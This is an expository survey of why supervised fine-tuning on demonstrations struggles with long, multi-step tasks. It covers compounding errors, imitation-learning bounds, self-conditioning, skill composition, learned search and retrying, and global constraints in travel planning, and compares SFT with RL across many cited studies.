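DAgger's guarantee depends on recoverability, meaning how much one wrong action adds to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Let u be the largest such increase. If a policy errs at rate ε in the states it visits itself, its total extra loss is at most uHε. When the expert can steer a drifting kart back within a few steps, u is small and the bound grows in proportion to H. But an irreversible action, such as deleting the only copy of a file, can make u as large as H, and the bound is then quadratic again.

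On-policy distillation is the modern form of this idea, with a teacher model as the expert. Plain SFT has no equivalent of steps 2 and 3.

### When longer demonstrations do not require more data

The quadratic bound takes the error rate ε as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, ask instead how many demonstrations a learner needs as the horizon grows. Their main result has four conditions:

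- The learner minimises the log loss, which is the SFT loss.
- The policy uses the same parameters at every step, as a language model does.
- The expert is deterministic, so it always takes the same action in the same state.
- The class of policies Π contains the expert's policy.

Let R be the largest total reward that a trajectory can earn and m the number of demonstrations. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most

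8R log(2|Π| / δ) / m

The horizon H does not appear in the bound. If the only reward is 1 for a correct final answer, then R = 1. In that case, with 1,000 candidate policies, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the policy's success rate is at most about 0.85 percentage points below the expert's, whether answers have 10 tokens or 10,000. If every step can earn a reward of 1, then R = H and the possible shortfall grows in proportion to H, still more slowly than H².

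To see why, imagine that the expert and the clone start in the same state and meet the same chance events. They visit the same states until they first disagree, so the probability that they ever disagree is the same whether one follows the expert's trajectory or the clone's. Demonstrations therefore contain evidence about how often the clone will leave the expert's path, though they don't show what it will do afterwards. The clone can lose at most R by leaving.

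The older argument multiplies by H twice, first to get from the error rate per step to the chance of an error anywhere in the trajectory, and then to count a loss at every remaining step. Under the four conditions, the chance of an error anywhere is already of order log|Π|/m, so the first multiplication is unnecessary. The log loss helps because the token losses add up to the negative log probability of the whole answer, so minimising it fits the distribution of complete trajectories.

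The result weakens when these conditions fail. If each step has its own policy, log|Π| grows with H, and the quadratic dependence returns for tasks that reward every step. If the expert acts partly at random, the guaranteed shortfall shrinks as 1/√m instead of 1/m. The number of demonstrations needed still doesn't have to grow with H when total reward is normalised, but it can grow as H² when every step earns a reward. Most SFT data fall under this weaker guarantee, because they come from people who phrase the same solution differently on different days or from models that sample their tokens.

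Foster and colleagues also prove that no interactive method, including DAgger, can improve on these rates for every class of policies. Interaction can still help on particular problems. In one two-step example, the expert's first action follows a very complicated rule, but its second action can easily correct a bad first one. A DAgger learner can ignore the rule and learn the correction, so it needs only a few episodes to match the expert's reward, while an offline learner has to learn the rule. This advantage doesn't depend on length, since the task has only two steps.

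Foster and colleagues tested the theory by cloning neural-network experts over horizons from 50 to 500 steps. The two main tasks were Walker2d, in which a simulated figure walks, and the Atari game BeamRider. Each clone had the same architecture as its expert, so it could represent the expert's policy, and the experts acted deterministically. The rewards were scaled so that the expert's average total was 1 at every horizon. On Walker2d, the clone's shortfall relative to the expert was largely independent of the horizon. On BeamRider, it shrank as the horizon grew, perhaps because each longer demonstration contained more examples of what to do.

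In the language experiment, by contrast, the shortfall increased with length for a fixed number of demonstrations. A small transformer learned to complete sequences of three kinds of brackets by closing every open bracket in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute the increase to the more complex policy that longer bracket sequences require. As evidence, they show that a measure based on the size of the expert network's weights also grew with length.

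That explanation is consistent with the theory, though weight size is only a rough proxy for how hard a policy is to learn. The bracket task is also closer to writing and agent work than walking is. A figure that walks for 500 steps repeats roughly the same movement, while a longer proof or program usually has more definitions and unfinished parts to keep track of. For such tasks, error may still grow with length even though H does not appear in the formula, because log|Π| can increase.

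### When the model cannot represent the demonstrator

The fourth condition, that some available policy matches the expert's, often fails in practice. A small student model may be unable to reproduce a large teacher's behaviour, and a demonstrator may have used information that the model doesn't have. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues study this case in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025). They measure how far a policy is from the expert's by the squared Hellinger distance over complete sequences, which Joshi and colleagues' proof also uses. They ask how much further from the expert's policy the learned policy can be than the closest available one, even with unlimited data. The approximation factor is the learned policy's distance divided by the closest policy's distance.

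For the log loss, this factor can grow at least in proportion to H. Suppose the best available policy is at a distance of 0.001 from the expert. Ignoring constants, training may select a policy at a distance of 0.01 when H is 10, and around 1, half the maximum, when H is 1,000. In the second case, the learned policy can behave very differently from the expert even though a nearly perfect policy was available.

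The factor can even be infinite. A policy that gives zero probability to something the expert does, however rarely, has an infinite loss if that event appears in the data, so training may reject a policy that is almost always right. Rohatgi and colleagues modify the objective to avoid this and reduce the factor to about H, but their method needs the expert's probabilities at each step. They also prove that every objective that adds up separate losses for each token or step, including those used in interactive methods such as DAgger, has a factor of at least order H in the worst case.

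The demonstrations contain enough information to keep the factor constant however long the sequences are. A statistical method called the ρ-estimator, which compares candidate policies over complete sequences, achieves this, but it requires solving one optimisation problem inside another, which is impractical for large models. For a simplified family of language models with fixed features, Rohatgi and colleagues prove under a standard cryptographic assumption that no efficient algorithm can keep the factor constant as H grows. When the vocabulary has only two tokens, they give a polynomial-time algorithm that reduces the factor from H to about H/K, for any fixed K.

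These are also worst cases. Training with the ordinary log loss avoids the growth with H if some available policy is close to the expert in χ² divergence, a stricter measure.

The three theoretical results start from different assumptions, so they do not contradict each other.

| What is given | How length can affect the result |
|---|---|
| A fixed error rate ε per step in the expert's states | Extra cost of up to H²ε, if each step costs at most 1 |
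| A model that can represent a deterministic expert, with log loss and shared parameters | No growth if total reward is normalised, and growth in proportion to H if every step earns a reward |
| A model that cannot represent the expert | A distance from the expert that can be of order H times the smallest achievable |

If the model can represent the expert's policy, more demonstrations reduce errors across the whole trajectory, and errors compound mainly because there is too little data. If it can't, some error remains however much data it is trained on, and the effect of that error may grow with the length of the output. The theory therefore gives more reason to worry about a small model that imitates long solutions from a much stronger one than about a large model that learns from solutions it could nearly have written.

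### Measuring the effect in language models

In *Backtracking When It Strays*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) looked for exposure bias in that situation. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter student on reasoning texts from two larger teachers, Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-120b, and compared the student's next-token probabilities after its own text with those after a teacher's text. The difference generally increased with length. This fits the theory, but the difference doesn't measure mistakes, because two correct solutions also diverge as they get longer.

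The teachers' predictions after student text also moved further from their predictions after teacher text as the text got longer. Wang and colleagues call this reversed exposure bias. It matters for DAgger-like methods, which assume that the expert chooses good actions in the learner's states. If the student's kind of mistake was rare in the teacher's training data, the teacher's predictions after it may be poor.

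Sinha and colleagues designed a task in which mistakes are easy to count. They give a model a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. In each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The model doesn't have to plan or recall any facts, so the test isolates how well it carries out a known procedure. Sinha and colleagues count a turn as correct if the model updates its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong.

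They tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and told them to answer without reasoning first. All but the smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. Accuracy per turn started near 100 percent and fell as the task went on. A constant accuracy of about 95.5 percent per turn would have led to about as many failed runs. The models were nearly perfect when they only had to look up numbers or add pairs of numbers, so the difficulty came from combining these operations while keeping track of the total.

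The decline could have come from the growing length of the context or from the models' own mistakes in it. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the earlier answers with artificial histories containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, the smaller models were still less accurate than at the start, which suggests that length itself has an effect, while models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect. As the share of errors in the history rose, accuracy fell for both small and large models.

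Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning: a model becomes more likely to make mistakes after seeing its own. They suggest that it comes from training models to predict likely continuations of text, since a list of wrong answers is likely to continue with another wrong answer. Errors would then accumulate faster than in the p^H calculation, where one mistake doesn't affect the chance of the next. However, the models had already been through their developers' full training, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect came from SFT.

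The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. These models had been through RL, which may have trained them to produce a correct result instead of a likely continuation. Their earlier reasoning was also removed from the context after each turn, so they reasoned from scratch at each turn, and their reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. The experiment changed both things at once, so it can't separate their effects.

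Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove self-conditioning. Keeping only the most recent turns in the context reduced it, but this works only when a task doesn't depend on older information. When asked to check their previous answers, the Gemma3 models did better at first but used up their context sooner, and the Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, partly because they made mistakes while checking.

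Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in one turn. Sinha and colleagues measured how many words a model could add up in a single answer with at least 80 percent accuracy. Without reasoning, none of the models they tested managed more than six. Among the reasoning models of 2025, Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 words and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If every step were independent, GPT-5's result would require about 99.99 percent accuracy per step.

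Keeping a running total is very different from an agent's usual work, so Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed runs on three agent benchmarks, looking for cases where an agent kept building on its own mistakes. They estimate that this happened in about 20 percent of failures on GAIA, which asks research questions, 33 percent on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, and 48 percent on ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation. These figures are rough because judging whether a step was wrong, and what caused it, is subjective in such tasks.

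Later work partly supports this. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) tested Qwen3 models of the same sizes and found that they did not lose track of a counter they wrote out. It contrasts this with a study by Pai and Xian, where models lost count of rounds they had to track implicitly over 196 dependent tool calls. Writing the state down therefore seems to prevent some errors.

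Newer models still do worse on longer tasks. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code for simulated 3D worlds in which the stages have to connect mechanically. On one of its tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth as high at 13 steps as on short sequences, as did Fable 5.1 running in the coding tool Claude Code. GPT-6 Astra's score fell much less when it ran in OpenAI's coding tool, Codex CLI, so the software around a model matters as well as its training. Neither benchmark planted errors in these newer models' histories, so it remains unclear whether they self-condition. Their scores could also fall because longer tasks give ordinary errors more chances to occur, as Peng and colleagues point out.

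### Whose states a model trains on

Exposure bias is a reason to compare training methods by where their states come from. Off-policy SFT trains on states from the demonstrations, while on-policy RL and on-policy distillation train on states the model reaches itself. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (Nie, 2026) argues that the source of the states can matter as much as the kind of feedback.

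Nie tested this on Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a very small model. The target task was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while TruthfulQA and MMLU measured how much the model lost in truthfulness and general knowledge. The mild SFT run used moderate settings, and the aggressive run made five passes over the data at a high learning rate. Each resulting model then served as a teacher for on-policy distillation. The table gives accuracy in percent.

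| Training | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8 | 30.0 | 43.6 |
| Mild SFT | 51.2 | 29.5 | 44.4 |
| Aggressive SFT | 42.0 | 24.5 | 36.4 |
| Distillation from the mild SFT model | 51.2 | 29.0 | 43.4 |
| Distillation from the aggressive SFT model | 46.6 | 27.5 | 43.0 |
| RL | 47.2 | 29.0 | 44.2 |

The student of the aggressively trained model did better than its teacher on all three tests. Nie's explanation is that the teacher's own answers led it into bad states, but it could still provide a useful training signal in the states the student reached. This is reasonable, but the student's scores on TruthfulQA and MMLU lie between the teacher's and the original model's, so the student may simply have picked up less of the damage from aggressive training.

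The results don't show that training on the model's own states is better in general. Mild SFT matched the best GSM8K score and beat RL by four points, with almost no loss elsewhere. Both SFT runs trained on dataset states but ended more than nine points apart on GSM8K, so training intensity mattered more than the choice between mild SFT and RL. The study also tested only one small model on one target task, with a minimal version of RL.

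The form of the teacher's feedback mattered too. When distillation trained the student to match the teacher's probabilities for only the next token, GSM8K accuracy fell to 4 percent. In the successful version, the teacher wrote a short continuation from each of the student's states, which gave the student several steps to learn from instead of one.

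## What a worked solution does not teach about multi-step reasoning

A worked solution shows the steps that succeeded but usually leaves out the abandoned attempts, the checks, and the reasons for choosing one step over another. A model that learns to reproduce such solutions may therefore lack what it needs to solve a new problem, even if it copies without error.

### The search behind a finished answer

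In puzzles based on the television game Countdown, the task is to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used them to study how models learn to put operations together. One hard puzzle gives the numbers 8, 8, 3 and 3 and the target 24. The finished solution is short:

8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3) = 24

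A person might find it like this:

1. Add all four numbers. The sum is 22, which is too small.
2. Notice that 24 is 3 × 8. Set aside a 3 and try to make 8 from 8, 8 and 3. Nothing works.
3. Set aside an 8 instead and try to make 3 from 8, 3 and 3. Nothing works here either.
4. Notice that 24 is also 8 ÷ ⅓. Set aside an 8 and try to make ⅓ from 8, 3 and 3.
5. Find that 3 − 8 ÷ 3 is ⅓, and check that 8 ÷ ⅓ is 24.

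The expression leaves out the three failures and the reason for turning to fractions. If SFT uses only the expression, it trains the model to write "8 ÷" before the bracket that makes dividing 8 a good start. To solve new puzzles this way, the model would have to do the whole search internally before writing the division sign. A model that writes out its attempts can build each one on earlier results.

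Park and colleagues compared several ways of training Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on puzzles with three and four numbers. One SFT run used only finished expressions. Another put a few wrong expressions, each labelled incorrect, before the correct one. RL gave a small reward for the right format and a large one for a correct expression. The table gives the percentage of puzzles each model solved at least once in 32 attempts.

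| Training | Three numbers | Four numbers | Five numbers (not in training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | 0 | 2 |
| SFT on finished expressions | 92 | 82 | 33 |
| SFT with failed attempts added | 59 | 25 | 4 |
| RL | 100 | 94 | 68 |

Adding failed attempts made SFT much worse. Park and colleagues generated the attempts at random, so none of them followed from the one before, unlike in the search above, where each failure narrows down what to try next. The loss trained the model to write these useless guesses as well as the answer.

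The comparison between SFT and RL is less clear. Park and colleagues ran each SFT version only once and offer the results as a reference point. Part of the gap may also come from the RL model's ability to reason before answering, since the model trained on finished expressions answered immediately.

The RL model also had trouble planning ahead. Its four-number expressions were right 88 percent of the time when they divided one pair of numbers by another, but 61 percent of the time when they divided a single number by a combination of the other three, as in the puzzle above. SFT on finished expressions produced the opposite order, with expressions that put the complicated part last becoming reliable first. The need to look ahead therefore can't be the whole reason SFT did worse.

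### Connections that no training path shows

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) analyses planning as finding a path through a network of nodes joined by one-way links. In a block-stacking puzzle, for example, each node is an arrangement of the blocks and each link is a legal move. The model receives a start and a target, then writes a path one node at a time.

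Their theorem assumes that the model chooses the next node from the target and the current node alone, which matched the behaviour of the one-layer transformer in their experiments. Let N(t, j, k) be the number of times the training paths move from node j to node k on the way to target t. The model with the lowest SFT loss then satisfies

P(next node is k | target t, current node j) = N(t, j, k) / Σ N(t, j, k′)

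where the sum runs over all possible next nodes k′. If the training paths never visit j on the way to t, every count is zero and the loss allows any choice at all.

Suppose a network has four nodes, A, B, C and D, with links from A to B, from A to C and from B to D. The training data contain three paths:

- From A to B.
- From A to C.
- From B to D.

A new question asks for a path from A to D. The data include every link, so a person could chain the link from A to B with the one from B to D. But no training path passes through A on the way to D, so a model that moves from A to C, a dead end, fits the data as well as one that moves to B. More copies of the same three paths would not change this.

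RL can find the missing path. A model asked to go from A to D may try C and fail, then try B and succeed, and the update reinforces the successful path. Wang and colleagues prove that if a correct path earns a reward of 1 and an incorrect path earns 0, with no penalty for moving away from the starting model, each RL update has the same loss as SFT on the correct paths the model has just produced. RL's advantage in this setting therefore comes from the new paths it finds. Their RL runs used the same pairs of start and target as SFT, so these were new paths between familiar pairs. One drawback is that the model's paths become less varied as training continues, even after it solves every training pair.

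The theorem applies to a model that writes its path directly. A model that first wrote "A leads to B and C, and B leads to D" could chain these links in text, so the result is a stronger argument against training on solutions alone than against SFT on solutions that include the search.

### When the demonstrator's steps are too large

Even a solution that includes every step may not suit the learner, because solvers differ in how much they can reliably do in one step. Suppose a calculation takes six operations. A model that does one operation at a time with 99 percent accuracy gets the right result 94 percent of the time. If it copies a demonstrator who does three operations at a time, it needs only two steps, but with 80 percent accuracy per step it succeeds only 64 percent of the time. A stronger model that could do three operations at a time with 98 percent accuracy would succeed 96 percent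 of the time, so the larger steps would suit it better.

SFT trains both models to use the demonstrator's step size. Under RL, each model can vary its step size, and training reinforces whichever size leads to more correct answers.

Chu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Pixel is All You Need*, observed such a change in small models that read and write only images. The question appears as printed text on a canvas. The model redraws the canvas with some of the working added, takes this frame as its next input, and repeats this until it has written an answer. The canvas is its only memory. In the demonstrations that Chu and colleagues call optimal, each frame carries out one to three operations, chosen at random.

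A model with 130 million parameters started at 23.7 percent accuracy on word problems about adding, removing, multiplying and halving a number of objects. Further SFT on optimal demonstrations raised its accuracy to at most 39.0 percent, while RL with the same compute raised it to 84.6 percent.

Chu and colleagues report the change in step size on a different task, evaluating arithmetic expressions. RL increased the average number of frames from 3.36 to 4.01 in a model of the same size, and from 3.34 to 4.53 in a model with 33 million parameters. Models that continued with SFT stayed between 3.3 and 3.4 frames. Smaller steps probably helped on word problems too, but the reported measurements don't establish how much of the gain came from them.

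In a separate experiment in the same work, a 130-million-parameter model that learned from supervised examples to solve word problems frame by frame reached 78.6 percent. The two experiments differ in several ways, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but imitation can clearly do better than 39.0 percent. A developer who knew which steps suited the model might get much of the benefit by writing better demonstrations.

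Four other tasks combined text with pictures, such as tracing curves and adding up the numbers they led to. For these tasks, Chu and colleagues used rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which they group under RL. It trained the model in repeated rounds on its own shortest correct solutions. At 130 million parameters, this method beat SFT on optimal demonstrations in all four tasks. In one that combined arithmetic, counting and painting a region, the scores were 73.2 and 61.0 percent. Since both methods used the supervised loss, the result suggests that a model can learn more from its own successful steps than from a demonstrator's. However, rejection sampling could make up to four updates per round, compared with one for SFT, so some of the advantage may have come from more training.

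### Combining skills

Larger problems often require a model to combine things it can already do. Suppose a model can reverse a string and can double a string's last letter. To reverse "cat" and then double the last letter, it has to produce "tac" and apply the second step to that, which gives "tacc". Demonstrations of each skill on its own never show the result of one being used as the input to the other.

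*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied a model that first learned individual string transformation functions, then trained with RL on problems that combined them. It could then solve combinations it had not seen in training, including ones with more than two functions. The ability also carried over to a different task, provided the model already knew that task's individual skills. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these results.

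Yuan and colleagues report that RL on single functions made the model better at those functions but did not teach it to combine them, so the RL problems had to include combinations.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found the same pattern in operations on data structures. In a single-skill problem, a model might have to insert 4 into the list [1, 2, 3] at a given position. In a composed problem, it might have to do an insertion, a deletion and another insertion, each applied to the result of the last. RL on single operations gave little or no gain on composed problems that mixed insertions and deletions. RL on composed problems improved performance on them and did about as well on single operations as RL on single operations did.

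Their explanation combines the accumulation of errors with unfamiliar situations. Let ε be the error rate on single-skill training problems and T the number of operations in a composed problem. The probability of failing the composed problem is at most

C × ε

where C measures how much more often situations arise in the composed problem, over all its steps, than in the single-skill data. If the two kinds of data match perfectly, C equals T, so 20 operations with a 1 percent error rate give a bound of 20 percent. If some situations are five times rarer in the single-skill data, the bound rises to 100 percent and guarantees nothing. Problems with several branches can also present a choice between operations, which never arises when a model practises one operation at a time.

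He and colleagues also ran SFT on composed problems, using program-generated step-by-step solutions. The SFT model did well on problems of the size it had trained on, but its accuracy dropped sharply on larger ones, while the RL model's accuracy fell less. The solutions included the intermediate steps, so missing steps can't explain the drop. But solutions that follow one fixed procedure may give a model little practice in recovering from its own mistakes.

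More ordinary tasks also provide evidence. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins existing problems so that the answer to one becomes part of the next. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with RL on the original problems solved 40.3 percent of three-part problems, compared with 69.4 percent when its RL data included two-part problems. In a small test by He and colleagues, RL on requests that needed a single call to a software tool did not generalise well to requests that needed several, while RL on the longer requests worked for both kinds.

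### Whether composition has to be demonstrated first

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) reached a less favourable conclusion about RL. They replaced the numbers 0 to 10 with arbitrary symbols and used arithmetic that wraps around at 11, which made it harder for the model to rely on what it had learned in pretraining. The problems asked either for the result of a series of operations or for the starting value that led to a given result.

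Before RL, two versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B learned from ordinary problems, and one of them also learned from problems that joined two parts, each with a single operation. Both then had RL on problems with three to five parts. The version that had seen two-part examples improved substantially, but the other did not improve at all, although it had the individual skills.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues acknowledge that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. A difference in how hard the first combinations were during RL could explain it. The model without composed demonstrations started RL on problems with at least three parts, and it may have had too few real successes to learn from. With only 11 possible answers, a blind guess would be right about 9 percent of the time, and a group of eight guesses would contain at least one correct answer about half the time. RL would then reinforce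 text that had nothing to do with solving the problem. Training on two-part problems during RL would test this explanation.

The Countdown study supports the view that demonstrations aren't always necessary. Park and colleagues removed every training puzzle built on the pattern A ÷ B + C, including more complicated versions, and trained the model by RL alone. Across 1,024 responses to each test puzzle, the original model correctly used the pattern 127 times on puzzles that called for it, and the RL-trained model did so 5,631 times. The original model could already write expressions of this shape but rarely chose them for the right puzzle, so it only had to learn from RL where the pattern worked.

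Together, these studies suggest that a model needs to train on short combinations of skills, either in demonstrations or in RL problems that it sometimes solves. Practising skills separately is usually not enough, as *OMEGA* (2025) also found for mathematical skills trained by RL. Whether demonstrations are essential seems to depend on what the model could already do.

It is also unclear how much of RL's advantage comes from the reward and how much from training on fresh attempts. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* compares RL with rejection-sampling fine-tuning in a transformer that had learned to rewrite strings of symbols one step at a time. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning improved the model at first and then levelled off, while the model trained with RL solved problems that the original model rarely solved even with many more attempts. But in Chu and colleagues'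 picture tasks, repeated training on newly generated solutions worked well with the supervised loss alone.

### Choosing a method and rejecting an answer

A worked solution shows which method its author used, but not when that method is better than another. Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested this with two methods for solving their symbol problems. Forward reasoning applies the operations in order, which suits a problem that asks for the result. Backward reasoning undoes them from the end, which suits a problem that asks for the starting value. In one set of demonstrations, they chose the method for each solution at random, whatever the problem.

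SFT covered problems with two to five operations. The table gives accuracy, in percent, on problems with six to nine.

| Methods in the demonstrations | After SFT | After RL on 2–5 operations | After RL on 6–9 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward only | 24.5 | 18.4 | 50.8 |
| Forward only | 57.0 | 48.0 | 58.3 |
| Both, chosen at random | 47.0 | 60.0 | 95.7 |

When the model had seen both methods, RL taught it to use the more suitable one for each type of problem. RL also made the model better at carrying out the methods, but only when the RL problems were harder than those in SFT. Models that had seen only one method did not discover the other. After SFT, the model chose between the methods at random because the demonstrations did, so SFT might have worked much better if each demonstration had used the suitable method.

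Deciding whether to keep an answer is another choice of this kind. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, propose that SFT trains a model to produce solutions more effectively than it trains the model to judge them. They describe reasoning as a loop in which the model makes an attempt, then either stops or tries again. Three probabilities describe the process:

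- s is the chance that an attempt is correct.
- c is the chance of stopping after a correct attempt.
- w is the chance of trying again after a wrong one.

In each round, the model stops with a correct answer with probability s × c. It tries again with probability s(1 − c) + (1 − s)w. If these probabilities stay the same from one attempt to the next, its final accuracy is

s × c / (1 − s(1 − c) − (1 − s)w)

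A model whose attempts are correct 40 percent of the time, and that always keeps a correct answer, has a final accuracy of 40 percent if it never rejects a wrong one. Rejecting half of its wrong answers raises that to 57 percent, and rejecting 90 percent of them raises it to 87 percent. Better judgement can therefore raise accuracy a great deal even if the attempts don't improve.

Zhao and colleagues tested this on multiplication with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The training problems were multiplications of four-digit by five-digit numbers, in either order. They trained one model with SFT on direct solutions, another with SFT on solutions that included checking and retrying, and a third with RL. The table gives accuracy in percent on 100 problems of each size.

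| Training | 3 × 5 digits | 3 × 6 digits | 3 × 7 digits | 3 × 9 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| SFT without retries | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| SFT with retries | 94 | 49 | 4 | 0 |
| RL | 92 | 90 | 72 | 34 |

Zhao and colleagues estimated from the models' outputs how often each one retried after a wrong answer. The RL model did so about 40 to 60 percent of the time, even on the largest problems, while the SFT model's rate fell towards zero as the problems grew. But the SFT model's first attempts also got worse more quickly than the RL model's, so poor judgement about when to retry accounts for only part of the difference between the models.

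Kang and colleagues varied the share of SFT examples in which a wrong answer was followed by a correction. At shares of 0, 50 and 100 percent, two models corrected their own wrong answers only about 4 to 6 percent of the time, with no clear trend. Training on examples with more reflection raised accuracy by about 4 points, but nearly all of the gain came from better first answers. The models had learned to write text that looked like checking, but they rarely corrected a wrong answer.

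Zhao and colleagues' mathematical explanation is less convincing than these measurements. They argue that an attempt may contain hundreds of tokens while the decision to retry is a single choice, so attempts dominate a loss summed over tokens, and that RL is more balanced because it applies the same advantage to both. But RL also sums over every token in an attempt, so attempts still contribute more terms than decisions. A simpler explanation is that RL rewards a retry when it leads to a correct answer and lets the model practise on its own mistakes, whereas in SFT the model usually learns to correct mistakes it didn't make.

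### Imitating the search as well as the solution

The multiplication results are also the best evidence that imitation can teach search. On problems with three and five digits, SFT on direct solutions reached 6 percent, and SFT on solutions with retries reached 94 percent, about the same as RL. Both SFT runs used the same loss, so the difference came from the demonstrations. When the demonstrations included checks and second attempts, the model learned to solve problems somewhat different from those in its training data.

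Developers rely on imitation for reasoning and agent work, as K2-V2 and MintAct show. A long reasoning text can include abandoned attempts and corrections that an edited solution would leave out, and SFT can train a student model on the whole text.

The quality and source of the search both matter. Random attempts failed in the Countdown study, and in MintAct, imitation passed on only skills that RL had produced. Imitation is still useful to a developer who has access to a good teacher, since the student doesn't have to repeat the teacher's search.

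Search learned by imitation may also fail sooner than search learned through RL as problems get larger. Adding one digit cut the retrying SFT model's accuracy from 94 to 49 percent but barely changed the RL model's. Demonstrations on larger problems might have extended the SFT model's range, but Zhao and colleagues did not test this.

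## Constraints that must hold across a whole task

SFT on solutions with retries taught a model to check and redo a multiplication. But in many longer tasks, the whole result can be wrong even though each part looks right. In a trip plan, for example, the total cost depends on every purchase, and a rule against repeating restaurants applies to meals that are days apart.

*DEEPPLANNING* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) distinguishes such global constraints from local ones. A local constraint applies to a single decision, such as choosing a three-star hotel with a washing machine, and looking at that hotel is enough to check it. Checking a global constraint requires looking at the whole plan, because a step that is fine in one plan can break the constraint in another. Rules given at the start of a task can cause similar trouble. If a traveller asks to avoid flights, a single flight breaks the rule,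 but an agent booking the journey home will notice only if it still takes the original request into account.

### A trip that exceeds its budget without a bad day

Suppose a traveller has $1,500 for five days, and an agent writes this plan:

| Day | Plan | Cost | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Train, hotel, dinner | $340 | $340 |
| 2 | Hotel, three meals, museum | $290 | $630 |
| 3 | Train to a second city, hotel, two meals | $330 | $960 |
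| 4 | Hotel, three meals, boat tour | $310 | $1,270 |
| 5 | Two meals, train home | $280 | $1,550 |

The plan is $50 over budget, but each day could appear unchanged in a good demonstration, such as one for a traveller with $1,600. It is also hard to say which step was wrong. The total passes the limit on day 5, but that is the cheapest day, and the traveller has to get home. Saving $50 on any earlier day would have fixed the plan.

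A model can imitate each day of a trip plan well and still exceed the budget for the whole trip. Suppose the days in the demonstrations cost $290 on average, with a standard deviation of $40, and every five-day trip stays within $1,500 because the demonstrator follows expensive days with cheaper ones. If a model reproduces the daily costs but ignores what it has already spent, about 29 percent of its plans will exceed the budget, assuming normally distributed costs.

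The same thing happens with a rule against repeating restaurants. If a model picks 12 meals at random from 60 suitable restaurants, every choice is reasonable on its own, but only 31 percent of its plans avoid a repeat.

### How little a broken constraint adds to the loss

The tokens that determine whether a plan stays within budget make up only a small part of the SFT loss. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained travel-planning agents on demonstrations whose final plans averaged 1,227 tokens. Suppose one token in a plan of that length determines the last hotel, and the model gives a probability of 0.5 to the affordable hotel in the demonstration and 0.5 to one that would break the budget. If the average loss on the other 1,226 tokens is 0.05, the hotel token contributes about 0.69 to a total loss of about 62, or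 roughly 1%.

The other tokens then contribute about 61.3 to the loss, and the hotel token contributes 0.69. If the model learns to choose the affordable hotel 99 percent of the time, the total falls by 0.68, or about 1 percent. If it instead gets slightly better at predicting the demonstrator's wording, so that its average loss on the other tokens falls from 0.050 to 0.049, the total falls by 1.2. Yet choosing the right hotel nearly doubles the plan's chance of success, while predicting the wording better may not affect it. A reward for meeting every constraint would instead give 1 to a plan with the affordable hotel and 0 to the same plan with the wrong hotel.

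The SFT loss does reflect global constraints, because it fits the model to complete sequences, as in Foster and colleagues' analysis. A model that matched the demonstrator exactly would exceed the budget no more often than the demonstrator does. But this match is hard to learn, because the model has to add up prices scattered across the earlier text to predict the affordable hotel. Until it learns to do this, it can reduce its loss more easily by improving other predictions. Demonstrations that include a running total should help, because each addition is then a local step.

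Successful demonstrations also contain no examples of how to rescue a plan that has run out of money.

### Travel planning after SFT and after RL

Wu and colleagues measured how much RL adds to SFT on TravelPlanner, a benchmark that simulates a travel agency. An agent uses six tools to look up cities, flights, distances, restaurants, attractions and accommodation, then writes an itinerary. The benchmark checks the itinerary against eight commonsense rules and the user's own requirements. Some of these rules are local, such as scheduling activities in the city where the traveller is that day, and others are global, such as visiting no restaurant or attraction twice. The user's requirements can cover the total budget, room type, house rules, cuisines and transport.

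Wu and colleagues generated the demonstrations by giving 5,000 invented requests to DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp-Thinking, a much larger model than the student models. They kept the 1,198 trajectories that met every constraint and followed the required format, with an average of 9.2 tool calls each. After SFT on these trajectories, the student models went through RL on about 1,000 other requests. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model, in percent. The graded reward gave credit for individual checks as well as for complete success, while the all-or-nothing reward counted only complete success.

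| Training | Single commonsense checks passed | Plans passing all commonsense checks | Plans meeting all user requirements | Complete success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| SFT | 77.1 | 33.1 | 31.3 | 19.7 |
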